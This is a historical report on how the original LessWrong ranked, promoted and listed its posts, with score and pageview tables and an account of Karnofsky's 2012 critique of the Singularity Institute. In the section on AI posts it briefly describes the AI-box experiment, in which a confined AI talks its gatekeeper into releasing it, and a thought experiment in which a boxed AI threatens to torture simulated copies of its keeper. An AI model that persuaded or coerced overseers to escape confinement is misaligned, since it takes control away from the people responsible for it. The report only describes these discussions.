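# How the original LessWrong picked out its best posts, 2009 to 2016: the Top list, promotion and the reading lists

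## The original LessWrong and its three ways of picking out posts

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about how people reason, why they hold false beliefs, and how they might hold fewer of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), started it in February 2009, and its first version ran until new software replaced it in March 2018. Almost anyone could post, and the archive soon grew too long for a newcomer to read easily. The site pointed readers to its better posts in three ways. A page called the Top list ranked posts by readers' votes. Editors promoted some posts to the front page. Volunteers kept reading lists on the site's wiki, mainly a guide to the Sequences, a long series of linked essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. The annual Review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old, began on the later site in late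 2019, with posts from 2018.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

The essays came before the site. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on the mistakes people make when forming beliefs. A notice from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), names Yudkowsky among the first writers and places the blog within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University group working on big questions about humanity's future. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* gives 21 contributors from an early snapshot of the blog, but Hanson and Yudkowsky soon wrote most of it. Their subjects included psychology, economics, probability and, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*, "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then".

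By November 2008 Yudkowsky wanted to move on to other work and asked readers what should come next. He pointed out that a reader, Kai Chang, had written the blog's most popular post, about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture. In the replies under *Whither OB*, readers asked for early versions of all three devices that LessWrong later had. One proposed a message board where submissions would move to the blog once they got enough votes from members. Another wanted "a benign dictator" to pick the best posts from a forum. A third asked for a table of contents to guide people who wanted to study the material. But one reader listed voting among things to avoid, and another said they had never seen an automated system that did not tend towards "mob rule".

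According to Rice's timeline, the new site opened in stages. A test version went live on 26 February 2009 with comments and voting, but ordinary users couldn't post. Posting opened on 5 March, which is probably why the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to early March. The wiki followed on 12 March. Yudkowsky brought over his old posts to seed the site, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

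Trike Apps, a software consultancy in Melbourne, built and hosted LessWrong using the open-source code of the link-sharing site Reddit. *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) credited FHI with bringing the site to its readers, and added that neither FHI nor Oxford necessarily endorsed anything on it. The page does not mention the Singularity Institute (SI), an AI-risk organisation connected to the site through Yudkowsky, who worked there as a researcher. SI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In the LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ*, members later listed MIRI among the organisations involved in the site, along with FHI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning in workshops. None of these organisations gave the site a full-time staff. According to *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019), the site relied on volunteers until a new team took over in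 2017.

### Why a blog about reasoning carried so much AI

Yudkowsky came to the subject of reasoning through AI. Around 2001 he ran SL4, a mailing list on transhumanism and superintelligent machines, where the reasoning of the people he argued with exasperated him. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. According to LessWrong's history page, he then worked directly on AI safety, the problem of building powerful AI that does no harm. He made less progress than he had hoped, and decided to teach reasoning first so that more people could do the research.

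He stated the motive openly in a 2009 essay, titled *Rationality* on the site Read the Sequences. He wrote that a "not-so-hidden agenda" of LessWrong was that many causes benefit from the spread of rationality, because people need to be a little more rational than usual to see the case for them. His own institute was the extreme example, and after years of "bogging down" he had taken up "the job of creating rationalists". He expected some of these rationalists to care about other things and thought that was fine. He also asked supporters of every cause, including his own, to be able to stop talking about it for a while.

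The seed material also included plenty about AI. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how suddenly a self-improving AI might pull ahead of the rest of the world. MIRI later made the exchange into a book, and its table of contents has more than 35 entries, including "Recursive Self-Improvement", "Hard Takeoff" and "Total Tech Wars".

LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky, banned discussion of AI for roughly the site's first two months. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named*, nobody was to discuss the singularity (the idea that machines smarter than people would transform the world) or artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) until the end of April 2009. Members joked about the forbidden topics and about the Singularity Institute as "The Institute that Must Not be Named". Yudkowsky felt that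 he had pushed Overcoming Bias too far towards AI in the preceding months, and he feared that a site for general readers would narrow before it was established.

After the ban ended, AI became one topic among many, and the wiki's FAQ lists it with psychology, game theory and economics. It probably drew more people than its place in that list suggests. Some of the first users came from SL4. In *Meta the decline of discussion now with charts*, a later thread about the site's troubles, one member recalled that the early LessWrong had more talk of futurism and AI, and that "those things brought people in". That is one person's memory, but it fits what Yudkowsky had planned.

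### Votes, karma and the two sections

As on Reddit, users could vote each post and comment up or down. A post's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a post with 30 upvotes and 4 downvotes scored 26. A user's karma was a running total computed from the scores of everything they had written, with posts in the main section counting for more than comments. Members often said a post's "karma" when they meant its score.

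Under the rules on Yudkowsky's About page, a user needed 20 karma points to post in the main section and 2 to post in the secondary one. Users could cast downvotes only up to four times their own karma, so someone who had never contributed could not downvote anything. The software collapsed comments with a score of -3 or lower. Members wrote in the FAQ that karma was otherwise mainly "useful for letting people know how great you are".

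In the same FAQ, members asked one another to vote on whether a contribution made the reader's picture of the world more accurate, not merely on whether they agreed with it. A comment that raised important points deserved an upvote even from someone who rejected its conclusion. The software could not enforce this, and not everybody thought it worked. One participant in the thread on the site's decline complained that voting favoured posts nobody could object to over interesting, and therefore controversial, ones. If that is right, a high score measured broad approval, which is not quite the same as importance.

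For its first year and a half, the site had a single area for posts. It then added Discussion, a second section for links, questions and half-finished ideas, and the older area took the name Main. The user Emile announced the change on 28 September 2010, according to the archive listing under the title *Proposal for a structured agreement tool* (2010), and within an hour and a half another user had put up a post to test the new section. The replies to *New discussion section on LessWrong* were mixed. Some readers thought the section would make open threads pointless, since those already let anyone raise any topic in the comments. One wanted a proper forum instead. The open threads survived and became a third, more modest place to post ideas.

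Under the FAQ's guidelines, Main was for longer pieces, of around two thousand words, that dealt with the site's core topics, had taken real effort and made a point that was new and not obvious. A link with a line of comment went in Discussion. Authors could also post in Discussion first and move the piece to Main if readers liked it. The sorting put some people off posting, because they feared being asked "was this really appropriate?" A member in the thread on decline described a steady deflation, in which material once good enough for Main became fit only for Discussion, and later only for an open thread.

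### Voters, editors and volunteers

Votes determined the Top list, so no individual chose its entries or had to defend them. The list ranked posts from all time by score, highest first, and users could view it for Main, Discussion or both together.

Editors chose which posts from Main to promote to the front page, where promoted posts had a green disk around the score instead of the usual grey circle. Yudkowsky's About page describes the result as "a filtered stream for the casual/busy reader". The editors considered popularity among other things, so votes had some influence here too, but a good score did not guarantee promotion. In the thread on decline, one author recalled a post with a substantially positive score that the editors had never promoted.

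Volunteers made the reading lists. They included the wiki's Sequences page and shorter guides by individual members, such as Academian's abridged introduction for people with a background in science and jimrandomh's suggested reading order. A list-maker could include old posts that no longer attracted votes and arrange them in a reading order, which neither the Top list nor the front page did.

### What would make these posts a canon

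In this report, a canon is a body of posts that members expected one another to know. It can be recognized by how members treat people who have not read it. They send newcomers to particular posts, expect writers on a topic to build on those posts, and correct people by pointing to an old post when someone repeats its point or makes a mistake it warned against. Popularity alone does not make an essay part of the canon, because thousands of people may enjoy it and vote for it without anyone thinking less of a newcomer who has missed it.

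The wiki's FAQ makes all of these points about the Sequences. It calls the Sequences page "probably the best place to start" with the archives. It advises writers to build on the Sequences when they cover the same topic, and warns that anyone who makes an error the Sequences warn against will likely get downvotes and a pointer to the relevant sequence. It also says that anyone who wants to claim an easy way of making superintelligent AI safe should do "lots of homework" first. The same warning applies to anyone who wants to claim that their god exists or that there is a universally compelling morality.

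It is harder to tell how strict the expectation was. In March 2010 Wei Dai, who had founded a mailing list on the philosophy of possible worlds, invited its members to join LessWrong. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, told them that newcomers had to have a good grasp of the state of the art in human rationality before posting, and linked to the Sequences page. The FAQ, which members were still updating years later, is less demanding. Its answer to how much a person must read before contributing is "Not that much", and a subset labelled "core sequences" should be enough for most discussions. Perhaps the demand had softened by then, or perhaps Dai, writing to a list full of confident arguers, put it more sternly than others would have.

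Members could also learn the material without reading it. One member in the thread on decline had never bothered with the Sequences, but had gone to many local meetups where people discussed them, and felt able to follow much of "the canon material". For this person, the canon was more a set of shared ideas than a list of posts. The Top list, the front page and the wiki picked out only posts, so each may understate how widely the ideas had spread.

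### Rise and decline

LessWrong's own history page puts the peak of activity in 2011 to 2013 and the low point in 2016 and 2017. At its peak the site drew over 15,000 pageviews a day. The user Gavin charted Discussion for the thread on decline and found that the number of posts had shrunk from 2011 while the average score per post held fairly steady. A member with access to the traffic data replied that visits had peaked in 2012 and had since dropped by perhaps 15%, much less than posting had. A reader of *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* concluded from its charts that pageviews had never fallen below their 2010 level, even if commenting had. People seem to have kept reading the site after they stopped writing for it, which would have made its old posts, and the means of finding them, matter more. According to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, writers left around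 2013 because MIRI had enough support for Yudkowsky to return to research, the community in the San Francisco Bay Area was growing offline, and prominent authors wanted their own blogs. Scott Alexander, one of the most popular, had started Slate Star Codex that February. Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, a magazine history of the movement, calls LessWrong the rationalists' "de facto common room", but by 2016 many of them had left.

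Some members missed having common reading. On 27 November 2016 Anna Salamon, who was trying with others to revive the site, published *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (Salamon 2016). She argued that LessWrong had once given the community a set of posts that everyone was supposed to read and could be assumed to have read, and that nowhere did so any more. Two weeks later another post, "Canons (What are they good for?)", linked back to hers.

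## How votes made the Top list, and which AI posts ranked highest

### From a vote to a rank

Every vote on the original LessWrong counted for one point, whoever cast it. The software sorted the Top list by score alone, without adjusting for a post's age, section or author, or for how many people had seen it.

An author's karma followed a different rule. Members gave the formula in the FAQ on LessWrong Wiki:

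karma = scores of all comments + scores of all Discussion posts + 10 × scores of all Main posts

A Main post at +54 gave its author 540 points, ten times as many as a Discussion post with the same score, but the two posts would have ranked equally on the combined Top list. When the site introduced the factor of ten, one member called it too dramatic and suggested two or three, because more people already voted on posts than on comments.

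The multiplier could affect ranks only indirectly. An author with the minimum 20 karma whose first Main post fell to -3 lost 30 points and ended at -10, too low to post in Main again, so there was good reason to try Discussion first. Users could also cast four downvotes for each point of karma. The 540 points from a successful Main post therefore allowed its author 2,160 downvotes, compared with 216 for the same success in Discussion, though hardly anyone is likely to have used that many.

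High scores probably also attracted more upvotes. Kaj Sotala, replying to Yudkowsky's *Posting now enabled* (2009), described seeing a comment with a relatively high score and feeling driven to vote it up. In July 2012 the site changed the default order of comments because the old order favoured those that had already risen to the top. The Top list of posts continued to use the plain score.

### Bigger audiences and imported essays

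Readership grew until 2012, so a good post from that year could get more votes than an equally good one from 2009. At least one member saw clear "karma inflation" when comparing older articles with newer ones. The advantage did not keep growing. Gavin's charts of Discussion for *The decline of discussion* show that the total karma readers gave each month fell along with the number of posts, so the average score stayed steady. Gavin left out posts at zero or below, which overstates the average. Comparing posts only with others from the same year removes most of the advantage that came from having more readers.

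The essays that Yudkowsky imported from Overcoming Bias were also at a disadvantage. Their first readers had read them on the old blog, before they could vote for them on LessWrong. The imported essays went straight into the archive, where people had to look for them, so they missed the votes that a new post could collect while people were discussing it. Nobody seems to have measured how many votes they lost this way. This matters for AI in particular because the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky took place before the site opened, so a low place on the Top list would be poor evidence of how many members knew it.

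### The AI posts and their scores

GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, ranks each year's posts by score, but its figures from April 2025 include votes that people cast long after the original site closed, some of which carried more weight. A participant in *What past highly upvoted posts are overrated today* (2020) explained that everyone used to vote with a strength of 1, whereas a vote on the new site could count for anything from 1 to 15. The same person suggested applying the new strengths to old votes, which would raise old scores even without new votes.

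The effect is large. In riceissa's *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, which dates from December 2018 or later, "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'" has 96 points and comes second among Yudkowsky's posts of 2012. By April 2025 it had 152 points but had dropped to fourth, because two of his posts on other subjects had gained more.

A July 2010 comment gives cleaner evidence for one quarter. A participant in *Open Thread* (2010) who wanted to print a magazine of the site's best writing listed the ten highest-voted of the roughly 120 posts from April to June. None of the ten was about AI, and their subjects included excuses, procrastination, Bayes' theorem, cryonics and happiness. Wei Dai's "Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit" came out that June and missed the ten. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity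 would want if it knew more and had thought longer.) In the later count, Dai's post has 78 points, more than the 72 of one post in the ten.

The table gives later scores for a selection of AI posts from 2009 to 2015. It is not a complete ranking, and it has nothing from 2011, 2014 or 2016. Several entries are about the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade a gatekeeper, played by another person, to let it out. Two of the scores for these entries come from links under Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and a third comes from pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015). A dash marks a score from a page that does not rank the whole year.

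| Post | Author | Published | Score | Rank in year | Source and date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI) | Holden Karnofsky | May 2012 | 330 | 3rd | GreaterWrong, April 2025 |
| The AI in a box boxes you | Stuart Armstrong | February 2010 | 170 | 11th | GreaterWrong, April 2025 |
| Reply to Holden on "Tool AI" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | June 2012 | 152 | 19th | GreaterWrong, April 2025 |
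| The genie knows, but doesn't care | Rob Bensinger | September 2013 | 121 | – | GreaterWrong, April 2025 |
| Friendship is Optimal | iceman | September 2012 | 114 | 39th | GreaterWrong, April 2025 |
| The Strangest Thing An AI Could Tell You | Eliezer Yudkowsky | July 2009 | 84 | – | riceissa, December 2018 or later |
| I attempted the AI Box Experiment (and lost) | Tuxedage | January 2013 | 81 | – | Tuxedage, November 2020 or later |
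| Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit | Wei Dai | June 2010 | 78 | 72nd | GreaterWrong, undated |
| Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI | Paul Christiano | December 2010 | 76 | 75th | GreaterWrong, undated |
| I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games) | Tuxedage | September 2013 | 62 | – | Tuxedage, November 2020 or later |
| UFAI cannot be the Great Filter | Thrasymachus | December 2012 | 61 | – | GreaterWrong, undated |
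| How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes) | pinkgothic | September 2015 | 56 | – | pinkgothic, about 2025 |
| So You Want to Save the World | Luke Muehlhauser | January 2012 | 54 | 162nd | GreaterWrong, undated |
| Tools versus agents | Stuart Armstrong | May 2012 | 49 | 188th | GreaterWrong, undated |

Few of the highest-scoring posts were about AI. Among the top 50 from 2010, only Armstrong's is plainly about AI. It is a very short thought experiment in which a confined AI threatens to simulate and torture copies of its keeper. The top 50 from 2012 include three AI posts, one of them My Little Pony fan fiction about an "optimization process". There are five if we also count a primer on decision theory and an explanation of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that AI theorists use.

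The posts closest to actual research did worse than those that presented AI as a puzzle, a story or a dispute. "So You Want to Save the World", Muehlhauser's introduction to the open problems in making AI safe, ranks 162nd for its year. On riceissa's list, Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement of a technical paper on self-modifying AI has 55 points, and his announcement of a report on the economics of an intelligence explosion has 45.

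### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

The biggest quarrel began on 11 May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to look at the Singularity Institute. The post explains why GiveWell would not recommend it (Karnofsky, 2012). Karnofsky posted it only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there.

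He first set out the institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people. It would probably try to maximize a utility function, a measure of how much it values each outcome, and nobody would be able to stop it. Human values are a tiny subset of possible values, so unless its makers took great care, the AI would in effect wipe out humanity. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendliness" that would show how to write a utility function consistent with what people want.

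Karnofsky's first objection was that even a machine built on such a theory would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent even if the institute had a safety argument it believed airtight and 100 of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience had checked it. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison to cryptography, where researchers prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that they had defined security wrongly, even after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought Dai understated the danger. The programmers might write their values down correctly but the values could lead to disaster, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that nobody noticed until it had already made large changes. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and this plan allowed no trial run.

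In his second objection, which became the best known, Karnofsky distinguished between an agent and a tool. Both use their data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays the answer and the reasoning behind it for a person to use or ignore. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver can take another. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software works this way or easily could, so people should expect the same of a very intelligent AI. He suggested that such a tool might even help solve the problem of Friendliness. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing on the idea and was adding to the risk by encouraging people to think about building agents.

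Karnofsky had heard several answers and did not accept them. Some people said that an AI rewriting its own code must become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop. Others thought a tool would need to act in the world to gather data, but he saw no reason it couldn't propose what to collect and let people decide. Some expected teams to build agents anyway in a race for power. He answered that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures against such people would do more good.

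He also saw in the organisation several properties that he associated with ineffective charities, and no specific evidence that its staff suited the task. He rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation, and noted that prominent people at the institute seemed to reject it too. He thought that withholding money at that point would serve the institute's mission better than giving it. But he considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising field for philanthropy, and said he would probably try to raise money for the institute if someone changed his mind.

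Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and largely conceded the organisational points. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered "in clear argumentative writing". He argued in a comment under the post that the institute was already making comprehensive changes, and a full reply followed. According to the LessWrong Wiki article *Holden Karnofsky*, Paul Crowley also opened Discussion posts for the separate points.

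Yudkowsky addressed the tool proposal in his own reply that June. He argued that Google Maps can show people what they need because a route is easy to judge, whereas a plan for changing the world has too many consequences for anyone to inspect. Someone would still have to specify which consequences the machine should report, and that would take much of the expertise that Friendliness research was meant to develop. This seems a strong answer to the claim that tools would make earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's first objection, which applies to the institute's plan whether or not tools are safe.

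### Persuasion, prior agreement or reputation

By the end of 2012 Karnofsky's critique was the most upvoted post in the site's history. At least seven posts from 2010 and 2012 have since passed it, led by Scott Alexander's "Eight Short Studies On Excuses" with 852 points.

LessWrong was founded by a researcher at the institute, yet its highest-scoring post, by Karnofsky, argued against funding the institute. Readers disagreed about what the votes meant. One thought Karnofsky had mostly collected points that had been "bubbling beneath the surface" for years, and that people were voting for a good summary of what they already believed. This reader suspected the main effect was that people would listen to Karnofsky more readily if he later changed his mind. Another reader, who came to LessWrong for cognitive science and philosophy, had never formed a coherent opinion of the institute and had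 often heard on the site that donating was a good idea. This reader said Karnofsky had "rather greatly persuaded" them. A third also found the post very persuasive.

A harsher commenter put the score down to Karnofsky's reputation, saying that other members had made similar criticisms but lacked his standing, so their posts had stayed in Discussion, where people almost ignored them. Opponents of this view pointed to critical posts that had done well, and members wrote in the FAQ that informed contrarian posts were "almost always voted up, sometimes massively". Someone else took the middle view that voters rewarded excellent dissent but forgave a weak argument more easily when they agreed with it, which seems plausible.

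It is impossible to tell from the score which of these explanations is right, because a reader who changed their mind and one who had always been sceptical each add one point. The FAQ advised against voting on agreement alone, but it made an exception for proposals, and a recommendation on whether to fund a charity is close to a proposal.

### What people voted for and what they read

Karnofsky's post had far fewer readers than its score might suggest. Google Analytics recorded 9,334 unique pageviews for it in 2012, counting repeated views in one visit only once. Muehlhauser's "How to Be Happy", from 2011, had 228,747. Ten posts written in 2012 drew more readers than Karnofsky's, and none of them was about AI.

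The same holds over the longer run. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* gives the 20 most viewed posts out of a total of 52.2 million pageviews for the site:

| Post | Unique pageviews (thousands) | All pageviews (thousands, highest first) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't Get Offended | 128 | 681 |
| How to Be Happy | 482 | 551 |
| How to Beat Procrastination | 342 | 378 |
| The Best Textbooks on Every Subject | 233 | 266 |
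| Do you have High-Functioning Asperger's Syndrome? | 168 | 188 |
| Superhero Bias | 154 | 169 |
| The Quantum Physics Sequence | 130 | 157 |
| Bayesian Judo | 126 | 140 |
| An Alien God | 113 | 125 |
| An Intuitive Explanation of Quantum Mechanics | 106 | 123 |
| Three Worlds Collide (0/8) | 93 | 121 |
| Bayes' Theorem Illustrated (My Way) | 112 | 121 |
| 9/26 is Petrov Day | 115 | 121 |
| The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8) | 98 | 109 |
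| The noncentral fallacy | 99 | 107 |
| Advanced Placement exam cutoffs and superficial knowledge over deep knowledge | 94 | 107 |
| Guessing the Teacher's Password | 96 | 102 |
| The Fun Theory Sequence | 90 | 102 |
| Optimal Employment | 97 | 102 |
| Ugh fields | 86 | 95 |

None of the 20 is mainly about AI. Several are imported essays, such as "An Alien God" and "Guessing the Teacher's Password", which found readers later despite missing their first votes.

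"Don't Get Offended" leads the table, yet it had a score of only 32 and no editor had promoted it. One reader pointed out that it ranked highly on Google for its own title, a phrase that many people search for. In unique pageviews, it falls well behind "How to Be Happy". The post on Advanced Placement exams had 107,000 views but a score of only 4, and it wasn't promoted either. Search engines brought in many people who had no account and perhaps no interest in the rest of the site, while the Top list reflected the taste of a much smaller group, the registered members who voted.

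Looking back over the popular posts of 2012, one member complained that voting favours posts that readers can take in quickly and already agree with. A difficult post takes longer to judge, so it gathers votes slowly even if it teaches more. Of the ten most viewed posts written that year, the member had learned something new only from Yudkowsky's "Logical Pinpointing", on what numbers are, which came eighth. They proposed a separate button for readers to mark posts they had learned something from.

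The same member admitted that LessWrong was better than Reddit in this respect, because its voters punished anything too shallow and even their crowd-pleasers were well written. The ten posts were also a poor example for a complaint about voting, because they were ordered by pageviews. Karnofsky's critique counts against the complaint too. It takes about half an hour to read and much of it is close argument about hypothetical machines, yet it ranked above every easy post on the site.

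## How editors chose the promoted posts

### From submission to the front page

Anyone with 20 karma could publish in Main without approval. The site's staff could then demote the post to Discussion or promote it to the front page. If they did neither, the post stayed in Main with a grey circle around its score. Authors who were unsure could start in Discussion and hope that someone moved the post up.

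On the About page, Yudkowsky gave five criteria for promotion: substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance. He did not say how much each counted or whether a post had to meet them all. Editors held links to a higher standard and would promote one only if it was "truly excellent". An editor could judge a post's popularity from its score but had to use personal judgment for the other four criteria. The promoted posts were meant as a filtered stream for casual or busy readers, so an editor might also have had reason to pass over a good post that only regulars could follow.

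Promotion also added a post to the site's RSS feed, so the post could reach subscribers who rarely visited the site.

### Who could promote a post

Members tried for years to find out who made these decisions. On 27 April 2010 the user Michaelsullivan, having noticed that some posts with very high scores still had grey circles, asked on LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:FAQ* whether promotion followed a formula or certain "blessed users" could promote whatever they liked. Another user, Jack, added an answer to the FAQ within an hour and a half, but admitted that it was a little vague "because the policy itself is vague". Jack then asked, "Is Eliezer the only editor?" Nobody replied on that page.

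The question came up again around the start of 2014, when Chris Hallquist started the thread *What is the Main/Discussion distinction, and what should it be?* One participant supposed that Yudkowsky and a few anonymous administrators decided, and found this reasonable, but wanted the site to say so clearly. Someone else linked to the list of moderators. A moderator answered that they could delete posts and comments but had found no way to promote other people's posts or move them between sections.

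The wiki had a separate list of editors, but one person on it said that editors could not promote anything. The site also labeled Yudkowsky, matt and wmoore "Editor" on their profiles, though none of them was on the list. The last two worked for Trike Apps, and one participant guessed that they probably did not promote posts. "Editor" seems to have sometimes meant a person who could correct the text of posts and sometimes a person who could choose them for the front page.

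In September 2015 a contributor who did not know how promotion worked was still posting to Discussion and hoping that "magically promotion happens". Another member explained that moderators could move other people's posts and Yudkowsky could promote them. This is the clearest account of these powers, but it contradicts the moderator in Hallquist's thread. Moderators may have gained the power to move posts in the meantime. By February 2016 Yudkowsky was apparently not the only person who could promote posts. Vaniver, a moderator working on the site's overhaul, wrote in *Posting to Main currently disabled* (2016) that "we" could still promote posts and would.

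Yudkowsky probably chose most of the promoted posts before then. But nobody seems to have published a record of who could promote posts in each year, why they promoted particular posts, or what share of Main posts they promoted.

### The unwritten rules

The editors revealed some of their working rules only in passing. In a comment that Hallquist quoted, Yudkowsky said he felt free to move a post to Discussion if its score stayed under 5, unless the post was about the site itself. He did this often but not always, and was more likely to when an upvoted comment had suggested the move. The published guidelines listed subject, length and originality as things for authors to consider, but did not mention a minimum score. Hallquist wondered how many other unpublished rules there were.

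Moves from Discussion to Main were easy to miss. One member had not noticed any since joining in September. Another pointed out that the site gave a post a new date when it moved, so comments older than the post showed that it had moved. By this test, two recent posts had each spent about two days in Discussion, one about meditation and one announcing an advice service, Cognito Mentoring. This member thought the second post had been moved because it was an announcement, regardless of the quality of its argument.

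By spring 2011, announcements of local meetups were crowding essays out of the promoted feed, and members had asked in several threads for them to go elsewhere. One member suggested in *Proposal* (2011) that organisers combine their notices into a single post. The member conceded that this would give people less warning of each meetup, and someone replied that people click on a notice when they see their own city in the title. A combined notice for seven cities appeared on 13 May.

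Two years later Yudkowsky proposed to go further. In *new meetup policy*, which riceissa dates to 11 May 2013, he suggested that the title of the weekly roundup name only cities that had never had a meetup or had gone a year without one. In weeks without such a city, the roundup would still appear in Main but editors would not promote it. Most of those who replied liked the idea. One recalled meeting someone at their country's first meetup who seldom checked LessWrong because it was "mostly meetups" and had found the notice for that meetup more or less by chance. Others feared that people would take the cities in the title for a complete list. Yudkowsky had put the policy up for comment, and it is unclear how closely editors followed it.

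### The front page of 2012

At first, promoted posts appeared on the front page of a site that was recognisably a blog. By July 2011, the front page was an introduction to the site with a list of promoted articles. In the replies to *Recent site changes Mon 4th July*, a reader complained that the articles themselves were hard to find because the menu made it look as if the visitor was already in Main.

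In March 2012 matt, of Trike Apps, discussed a further redesign in *What if the front page*. The thread includes figures for the pages where people entered the site between 13 February and 14 March, leaving out those who arrived at an individual post:

| Page | Visits starting there | Share from new visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Front page | 60,038 | 23.77% |
| Newest Discussion posts | 5,972 | 2.34% |
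| Promoted posts | 1,992 | 9.69% |
| Newest Main posts | 1,886 | 3.50% |
| Discussion | 1,605 | 5.17% |
| About page | 1,439 | 19.39% |

The front page received about 14,000 visits from newcomers that month. Fewer than 200 began on the page of promoted posts, which was supposedly for casual readers. Promoted posts therefore depended heavily on their links from the front page and on the RSS feed. New visitors made 51 percent of all visits to the site, so a large share of newcomers must have landed on individual posts and bypassed the editors' selection.

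The new front page went up later that month. It had a large picture of a brain with links to parts of the site, above an introduction, some featured articles and the most recent promoted posts. Readers in the thread *New front page* said the picture was far too big because they had to scroll past it to reach anything else, and the developers agreed to try a smaller one. Another reader wanted the Sequences to be more prominent because they were "the main value of this site".

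At the time of Hallquist's thread, the front page showed the titles of the four latest promoted posts, so a promoted post got attention there until newer promotions replaced it. One member could see only the top of the list without scrolling, even on a large monitor. A programmer with 18 years' experience had read LessWrong for over a year before discovering its discussion section, because they kept seeing the same few titles on the front page and assumed there wasn't much else.

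### Did the bar keep good writers away?

Early in 2013 Wei Dai asked why certain people did not post more often. Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, answered that writing for the site was "a chore" because it demanded careful references, airtight reasoning, an obvious connection to rationality, very little humour and no politics. Kaj Sotala agreed about politics but not about the rest, because editors had promoted some of his posts that were rough sketches without references and others that were full of unnecessary jokes.

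Both may have been right, because good writers could still stay away if they believed editors were stricter than they really were. Hallquist said that trying to work out where a post belonged often made blogging on LessWrong feel like a chore. He asked for a clear standard that would not send a significant part of Yudkowsky's original essays to Discussion. He also had the highest karma for the previous 30 days, even though he was in the middle of a programming course and had little free time, and he took this as a sign that far too little good material was appearing in Main.

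Hallquist was also thinking of his own series on the nutrition writer Gary Taubes, which some readers thought unsuitable for Main. One told him to ignore the wiki's factors, because the real division was quality as measured by votes, and people had not liked the posts. Another saw the factors as a cluster, where a post strong on some could be weak on others. This reader went through them for him and concluded that the series was well written but still belonged "solidly in Discussion". Hallquist replied that a cluster might describe how people judged posts, but a community needed clearer rules. One participant then rewrote the wiki's guidance, without claiming that it represented any consensus.

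Some people defended the high bar. One compared Main to a newspaper's columns and Discussion to its letters page, so if a hostile journalist quoted something silly from Discussion, members could say that it was just some guy. Another thought Main's purpose was to show newcomers the best work from the site's whole history, so it did not need a steady supply of new posts, and the bar could rise as that work accumulated. But the latest promotions took up most of the front page's space for posts, and newcomers had to look elsewhere for older ones.

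Some members made the more serious accusation that editors held back dissent. One commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute argued that expecting long, scholarly posts was a form of "soft censorship", because good objections from people who disliked writing footnotes would end up in Discussion. The commenter also said that an editor had demoted one of the commenter's posts that day, before it had received any downvotes, and that editors had refused to promote a political post with 781 comments because they disliked the subject.

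Neither example proves much. A new post can have no downvotes and still score under 5, so Yudkowsky's rule might explain the demotion. The site openly discouraged political posts of every kind, and a long argument in the comments was never a criterion for promotion. Other members also doubted that putting a post in Discussion kept people from seeing it, since by then Discussion seemed to have more readers than Main. The point about scholarly form is harder to dismiss, because it matches what Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, said about the bar.

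### Editors or a score of 20

The user shminux proposed in Hallquist's thread that the software promote any post that reached a score of 20. Authors would no longer have to worry about whether their work was good enough for Main, and nobody would have to guess what the editors wanted.

Opponents complained again that voting favours easy posts. Someone suggested giving more weight to the votes of members with high karma, but this would not help if experienced members also favoured easy posts. Another worry was that readers who upvoted a post because they wanted more like it would now also be voting to put it in Main, and might hold back. One member therefore suggested that a score of 20 should only trigger a poll on whether to move the post. Another proposed keeping the editors but requiring them to give a specific reason for not promoting a post above that score.

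A threshold of 20 would also have been low, at least for well-known authors. On riceissa's list, 24 of the 29 posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 outside the Sequences have 20 points or more, including a job advertisement and a request for help naming a new institute. These scores include some later votes, and his posts usually did well, but a rule that let through so many would hardly have been a filter. The case for editors was strong in principle, but it depended on their looking at posts regularly, and one member suspected that they did not have time to judge every post in Discussion.

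### Which AI posts did they promote?

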